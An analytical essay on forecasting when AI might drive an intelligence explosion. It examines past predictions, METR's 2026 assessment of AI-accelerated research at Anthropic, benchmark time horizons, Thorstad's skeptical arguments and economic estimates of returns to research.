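About 42% of the judgements were favourable at ten years and 24% at twenty. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, but they had no comparison group, so nobody knows how an ordinary computer scientist's predictions from 1999 would have scored. The percentages also give every statement equal weight, including the one volunteers judged most accurate for 2019, that a human underclass would still be an issue.

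Armstrong and colleagues were less impressed by the gap between the volunteers' marks and Kurzweil's own, since someone who counts most misses as hits can't learn much from them. They therefore recommended paying more attention to his model of exponential progress in computing than to his personal judgement.

Kurzweil may expect things too soon, and future graders can test two versions of this idea. If he is usually about ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should come true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, most should come true by 2039.

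### An infinite population in 2026

Von Foerster's population model, mentioned in the first section, is the best-documented failure of a forecast based on hyperbolic growth. In 1960 he and two colleagues at the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They supposed that people, unlike flies in a bottle, can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster in percentage terms. This gives

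dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k),

where N is the population and a and k are constants. The best fit had k = 0.99, so the exponent is about 2, as in the hyperbolic example in the first section. Solving the equation with the fitted values gives

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87. That is 13 November 2026, which happens to be a Friday.

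| Start of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion |

For decades the formula seemed to underestimate the world's population. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms observed in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. It fell behind soon afterwards. When the predicted date arrived last month, the population was about 8.3 billion.

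The formula's error was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the total population. Under the formula, annual growth would have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, and by 1980 it was below the formula's figure and falling. A demographer who tracked only the total would have missed the change for another fifteen years. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to AI progress should similarly check whether the doubling times are still getting shorter.

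Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, not because they ran out of food or space. *End of the world in 2026?* makes the usual criticism that the model ignores finite resources, which doesn't explain this slowdown. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that to stop growth, families would have to shrink to a little over two children, and thought this would be extraordinarily difficult to arrange. By 2020 the world average was about 2.3. Their equation made growth depend only on population size, so it couldn't represent a change in how many children people wanted.

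The prediction named a specific Friday, but its stated margin of error was 5.5 years either way, and even that applied only if the equation was right. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent, reaching infinity around 2100, also fits the two thousand years of historical data reasonably well, so the fit left the date uncertain by at least seventy years.

### Forecasts that were too slow

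AGI has not arrived, so the only forecasts of its date that have been proved wrong are those that were too early, such as a forecast that it would arrive by 2010. A forecast that it won't arrive before 2100 can be proved wrong only if it arrives sooner. To see whether forecasters also predict dates that are too late, we have to look at smaller events that have already happened.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) to predict how well AI would do on three benchmarks and whether it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did better than most participants expected on all four questions. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved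 in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

These four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models affected them all. Benchmark scores can also rise faster than practical usefulness. Even so, people who were good at forecasting other things expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred the other way, by predicting progress that was too fast. It described, in stages, how AI might reach superhuman ability by the end of 2027. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025. They found that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a development the scenario expected in two years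 would take about three. Like Kurzweil, they were grading their own work, but they published a figure that counted against their forecast.

Forecasters have also moved their dates both earlier and later. In 2020, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 the median had moved to about 2031, and during 2025 it moved later, to about 2033. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from about 2050 at the start of 2020 to 2027 at the end of 2022, then to around 2030 in late 2025.

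The median date on Metaculus moved almost forty years closer in four years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is always twenty years away. But such a large shift also makes the later medians hard to trust very far. Some of the movement was a reasonable response to new systems such as ChatGPT. The rest suggests that the earlier forecasters were overconfident.

### What follows from a bad record

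If forecasts of AI are unreliable, the natural correction is to spread the probability of its arrival over more years, including some early ones. Even if we ignore the current predicted dates, it doesn't follow that AI is a long way off.

The forecaster in the first section gave AGI a 10% chance by 2032, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2086. If she decides that people like her have been overconfident, she might make her lognormal distribution 50% wider on the logarithmic scale while keeping the same median. Her 10% date would then move from 2032 to 2029, and her 90% date from 2086 to about 2133. The chance she gives to AGI within five years would rise from 7% to 16%, so persuading her that nobody can predict AI would make her take the near future more seriously.

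Moving the median date later requires evidence that forecasters tend to predict things too early. There may be such evidence for individual forecasters. Most of Kurzweil's clearest misses were things he expected too soon, so it would be reasonable to move his other dates later. But the five predictions for 2019 that all the volunteers marked false were about virtual reality and touch at a distance. A correction based on those may not apply to AI, where the tournament's experts expected slower progress than occurred.

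That AGI didn't arrive in past decades is also evidence for later dates. Suppose someone in 1966 gave 50% credence to each of two views. On the first, AGI had an even chance of arriving in every twenty-year period, and on the second it had an even chance in every two hundred years. Sixty years without AGI has a probability of one in eight on the first view and about four in five on the second. If they learned nothing else, their credence in the first view should have fallen to about 13% by 2026.

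That large change is based on the absence of AGI, and it would have been just as large if Good, Vinge and Kurzweil had never predicted anything. It doesn't account for anything else that has happened since 1966, including how much AI systems have improved, which could move the estimate back towards the faster view.

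## What evidence about timing exists at the end of 2026?

When Good made his argument in 1965, no machines were helping to design their successors, so nobody could check it against them. Such machines now exist, and in the autumn of 2026 outside researchers went into an AI company to measure how much difference these machines make.

### METR's report on Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI systems can do. From 12 August to 29 October, four of its researchers studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, data on its algorithms and computing power, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys,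 but in a few cases withheld information as too sensitive. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The real uncertainty is wider than that interval, which reflects only one way of analysing the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR's researchers said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. They also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the speed-up is only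 a return to normal.

The result also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models rule that reading out. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

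METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. People still ran the research, and AI mostly assisted them. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it had little confidence in its latest view.

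All of this evidence is about one company, and it covers only well-specified tasks with answers that someone can check. A model could improve quickly at those tasks but slowly at choosing which research question to pursue.

### How far to trust it

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

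Readers have to take METR's word for the most important claim, that AI is the main cause. METR admitted that this asks the public to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported critics' doubts that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it accepts free access to the companies' models.

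METR's record suggests that this dependence has not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the November report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz noted that the team had not initially expected substantial acceleration. Because the team has contradicted Anthropic and changed its own mind, its testimony deserves much more weight than an executive's announcement that the singularity has arrived.

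### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) roughly estimates that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the report or see the unredacted version.

Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the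 speed-up needed to keep going is larger still. Cotra settled on a speed-up of about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. Cotra was surprised by how well the figures agreed. But METR had explained in its May review that such surveys are weak evidence because samples are small, the framing of questions affects the answers, and earlier studies had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

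Code output is easier to count, but it is still unclear how well it reflects productivity. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with this inference, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

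The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then grew uneasy about them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, noticed that METR had ruled out training compute as the cause but not compute for experiments. He used a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast, researchers must become 5.3 times as productive if R&D compute stays on trend, but only 3 times as productive if the company also doubles its R&D compute relative to trend. Tadepalli thought it very likely that Anthropic had bought more compute, because a company whose researchers had become faster would have strong reason to do so. He estimated that AI would then account for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's figure of 80%.

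In an account of the past year, AI may still deserve the credit if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive. Who gets the credit matters less for a forecast, because a loop that needs more and more experiments also has to wait for more chips.

Tadepalli also tested the large speed-ups by calculating how much compute a company could give up in exchange for them. In Greenblatt's model, a sevenfold speed-up in labour multiplies progress by 7^0.55, or about 2.9. A company with that speed-up could lose 91% of its R&D compute and still progress about as fast as before, because the loss would multiply progress by 0.09^0.45, or about 0.34. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the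 latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. This implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

The comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI asked about the gain since GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant, while Anthropic's staff compared working with AI to working without it. The true speed-up is probably between 1.3 and 12, a very wide range for the number that matters most in this argument.

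### Time horizons

Before November, forecasters relied mainly on another METR measurement, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, and the 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours completes about half of the self-contained tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, which doesn't mean that it can do an employee's job for a day.

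In METR's figures from January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has one of 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but growth since 2024 has been faster. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold in a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four.

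The strongest models have since exceeded the range the test can measure reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours and warned that higher values were unreliable. The test has too few tasks that long. Suppose a model completes nine out of ten of the 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is the greater length at which its success rate would fall to one half, which nobody has observed. The result at 16 hours fits a horizon of 144 hours if the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, but it fits 48 hours equally well if the odds fall to a quarter with each doubling.

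Longer tasks would help with that, but test tasks would still differ from ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. The length of real tasks that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail, so his finding doesn't contradict METR's report. Both could be true if AI is improving much faster on benchmarks than on messy work.

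Even a perfect measurement of the horizon would not give a date unless forecasters also knew what horizon the predicted event requires. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the trend to try to predict when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding, and they admitted "huge weaknesses" in using it this way. Nobody knows what horizon that would take, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether the doubling time will keep getting shorter, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously.

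Earlier in the year Kokotajlo had lowered his guess for the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. He did so because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of the trend, though the change may have been sensible. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date about six months closer. In August the three forecasters switched to a method they preferred, extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers, which depends on the disputed speed-up figures.

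### Superhuman researchers in 2027?

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7, which they calculated is five months ahead of their scenario. In February they had judged progress to be at 65% of the scenario's pace.

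All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, still gave a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

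The forecast depends on AI's share, which is disputed. If Tadepalli is right that the share is under half, the same calculation gives an AI-driven pace below 1.45 instead of 1.7.

It also depends on the acceleration continuing. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since. If Anthropic keeps going at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress at that rate. If the pace doubles again each year, they will bring twelve years' worth. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year, assumes that the acceleration compounds like this. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but it could not publish enough for outsiders to tell which case is right.

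Tadepalli (2026) replied on 22 November in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. His main objection was that METR studied only the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that rivals top experts in everything as another research problem, which faster research would solve sooner. People who expect slower progress usually deny this, because they think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, which takes time to collect however clever the researchers are. For example, an AI that is brilliant at designing neural networks might still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial before it learned what a good physician knows.

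Tadepalli is right that METR's findings don't bear on that step. But they can still lead a reader to expect superintelligence sooner, because they make the step before it more likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of the second step by the same date. Her probability for both is 6%. If the report leads her to double the first figure but not the second, that probability rises to 12%. To reach the AI Futures Project's range, she would also have to change her estimate for the second step, which would require different evidence.

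He also pointed to Google DeepMind, which many observers, himself included, no longer considered a leading laboratory. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to pull away with the help of better internal models. DeepMind's new Gemini models then did very well on benchmarks, which counts against that theory. It is weaker evidence against acceleration in general, since DeepMind's researchers use AI too.

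Other forecasters took positions in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. Mother Jones found that even most people who work on catastrophic risks from AI expected the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months.

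### Slower forecasts

Larger groups of forecasters give later dates, but for different events.

| Forecast | When made | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a short set of tests, including exam mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
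| Metaculus, "first general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |

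All the slower forecasts predate METR's report, and the AI Impacts survey is three years old. Some of the forecasters would probably give earlier dates today. Groups like the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated the likelihood of AI's recent successes on benchmarks and in mathematics.

Different definitions explain part of the gap. Metaculus's second question includes a physical task, so a system could outperform every human researcher at computer work and still not meet its criteria. The institute's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance of that, and without the assumption the median date would be later than 2050.

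The wording of a question can matter even more than the definition. AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about machines that could do every task and, separately, about the full automation of every occupation. The two events sound almost the same, since an occupation is a collection of tasks, but the researchers gave the first a 50% chance by 2047 and the second a 50% chance only by 2116. This 69-year gap makes the survey better evidence that researchers are unsure than that AI will come in any particular decade.

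Anyone who discounts the fast forecasts because their authors changed their minds within three months should therefore discount these too. Their medians have moved less lately, but nobody has specified a measurement that could show them to be wrong.

None of these dates is for a singularity either, because an AI that only matched the best human experts would still be less capable than Good's machine.

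| Evidence | What it measures | Step towards a singularity that it leaves unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| METR's report on Anthropic | The pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at one company, and AI's share in it | That the pace will keep rising, and that the gains extend to open-ended research |
| Staff polls and code counts | How productive researchers feel, and how much code they merge | That more output means proportionally more discoveries |
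| Time horizons | The length of self-contained task that a model completes half the time | That some particular horizon is enough to replace a researcher |
| Company data on real work, from Naam | The length of task that AI completes in practice at OpenAI and Google | That AI will overcome the gap between tests and real work |
| The forecast by Lifland and colleagues | The judgement of a few specialists, based on a model and on METR's estimates | That a superhuman AI researcher soon leads to expert ability in every field |
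| Metaculus and the expert surveys | Opinions about when AI will reach various human levels | That an intelligence explosion follows once it does |

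## Must a claim this large be proved before it deserves any weight?

None of the evidence so far shows that machines able to match human researchers would go on to far surpass them. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most careful case that supporters of this claim have not met their burden of proof. He grants much for the sake of argument, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects only to the growth that believers expect to follow.

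### How much growth the hypothesis needs

Thorstad's definition requires the intelligence of self-improving machines to keep growing at an accelerating rate until they are far beyond people. He quotes the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who ask for at least a hundred to a thousand times the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. A few years of fast growth that then levelled off would not meet the definition.

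Bostrom gave a formula for the growth in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one more unit of intelligence requires. Bostrom supposed that a more intelligent system contributes more effort, and that doubling its intelligence halves the effort needed for each further unit. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

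Those figures fit the equation

dI/dt = cI(1 + I),

where I starts at 1, t is in months and c is (ln 2)/18. Inside the bracket, the 1 stands for the effort of outside researchers and the I for the system's own effort. The I in front of the bracket comes from the falling recalcitrance. Changing only that factor gives very different results:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
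|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (Bostrom) | 7.5 months | 17.9 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The fastest and slowest cases differ by a factor of two at the first doubling and more than a thousand at the end. Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on how recalcitrance changes.

### Why growth might slow

One of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is a rule about evidence, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The other four are about growth.

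Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. Chip makers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 by using far more people and money, even as the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. An AI might be a better researcher, but Thorstad replies that the supply of discoveries would still be shrinking.

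Bottlenecks are the next reason. If nine-tenths of the work in a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. That limit holds only while the slow part remains a tenth of the work. If it shrinks to a twentieth and then a fortieth, the limit rises to twenty times and then forty.

Physical limits also stop growth eventually. Thorstad notes that transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. But a limit supports his argument only if growth reaches it before machines are far ahead of people, and he doesn't estimate where that limit lies.

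His last reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

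The chess example is weaker than it looks, because the Elo scale for rating players is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo means exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the year after his paper, grows exponentially, but it is unclear whether a task twice as long takes twice the intelligence. Until someone defines a unit of intelligence, this argument gives little support to either side.

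### What Chalmers and Bostrom offer

Chalmers based his argument for an intelligence explosion on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a 10% better designer builds a system that is at least 10% better, and the same holds for each system after that, the improvements never fall below 10%. As evidence, he cited Alan Turing, who he thought was only slightly more able than an average person but who designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

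Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of computing, when easy improvements were still plentiful, so it can't show that the same ratio would hold after many rounds of improvement. He also points out that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Both replies seem right.

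Bostrom offered more detail, and Thorstad goes through five of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Three are that programmers could quickly tune the first computer copy of a human brain, train a system on much more data, or run a system on better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all three are plausible but sees no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough. The other two are that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might become good enough at general reasoning to improve itself rapidly. Thorstad says these only restate what Bostrom has to show.

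Bostrom also appealed to history, but the history of chips does not support the first row of the table. He asked readers to suppose that computer systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software, while the effort stayed about the same. Recalcitrance would then have fallen in proportion, but the effort behind Moore's law rose about eighteen-fold.

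### The size of an extraordinary claim

An extraordinary claim, in Thorstad's sense, has a low prior probability, the credence it deserves before the evidence in question comes in. Bayes' rule then says how much evidence it needs:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose someone gives a singularity this century a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds become 10 to 99, or a probability of 10/109, about 9%. The claim is still probably false, but it is now about nine times as probable. Someone who ignored all evidence short of proof would have stayed at 1%.

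| Prior | After evidence ten times likelier if true | After evidence a hundred times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% |

For a claim that starts at a 1% probability, "extraordinary evidence" therefore means a likelihood ratio of about 100 just to reach even odds. Two independent findings with a ratio of 10 each are as strong as one with a ratio of 100. But if both findings come from the same company's test scores, multiplying their ratios counts much of the evidence twice.

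In a 2022 working paper, Thorstad recommended "very low credence" in the hypothesis and called its growth assumptions implausible. In the published version, Thorstad recommends "low credence" and calls the assumptions undersupported. A burden-of-proof argument can justify this weaker wording, because a claim without good arguments for it stays at its prior probability. But Thorstad still writes in the published version that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. That conclusion requires evidence against the hypothesis, and Bayes' rule applies to that evidence too.

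Falling research productivity is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it first appears. Thorstad himself notes that many arguments for a singularity already account for diminishing returns. If nearly every field shows them, we should expect them in AI whether or not an explosion is coming, so finding them there is little evidence either way. How steeply the returns diminish would distinguish the two cases.

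### When AI research feeds on itself

Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number, r. For AI software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses r to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research.

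Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let S be the research done so far and A the efficiency of the software, both starting at 1. By the definition of r, A = S^r. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so research accumulates at a rate proportional to A:

dS/dt = gS^r.

This is the equation for the growth of knowledge from the first section, with r as the exponent, so the loop explodes only if r is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is twice as long when r is 0.5 and about 30% less time when r is 2.

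Research can therefore get harder with every discovery and still accelerate. Thorstad's best-known figure illustrates this. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of capacity, which puts r at about 5. Because people did the research, and doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of engineers, Moore's law did not lead to explosive growth. If chips had been able to do the research in proportion to their capacity, those returns would have been more than enough to cause it.

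Much depends on that "if", and for software r is much closer to 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found estimates on both sides of 1 and warned that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated r from chess programs, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden from computer vision. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares these with a new estimate, based mainly on how quickly the computing needed to run a model at a given level has fallen. The last column below shows what each central estimate would imply if the first doubling of efficiency took a year.

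| Estimate | Based on | r | Range | Growth becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running models, and training | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 23 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 9 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 7.5 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.6 years |

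Only the estimate for language models has a range entirely above 1. The last column shows how much a date depends on r, which researchers can't yet measure to within a factor of two. It isn't a forecast, since r may not stay constant.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) leans towards the higher estimates. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would speed up tenfold within about a year and a half. By then one developer's chips could do the work of millions of top researchers, so the first doubling might take far less than a year.

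### Is AI research past the threshold?

The simple model treats research as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI already handles, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can handle. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, which is Thorstad's bottleneck. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion can still happen while people do some of the research, as long as their share of the tasks shrinks fast enough.

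His central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The more useful result is that nearly half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate at which efficiency is improving. None of the draws produced an explosion when that rate was in its slowest fifth, while 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth.

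Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the loop is already strong enough. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining when this product is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress).

They put the first term at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A one-point gain on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

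To estimate the actual figure, they noted that Anthropic's leading model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Staff have since claimed a twelvefold gain, but with more capable models, so that gain is spread over more points.

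The 9% is probably too high as an average, since people tend to overestimate their own gains and labour is only one input to research. It may also be too low for the latest models, because the benefit per point seems to be rising. In a note on the paper (METR, July 2026), two of its authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A result below the threshold is also compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, because AI can make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

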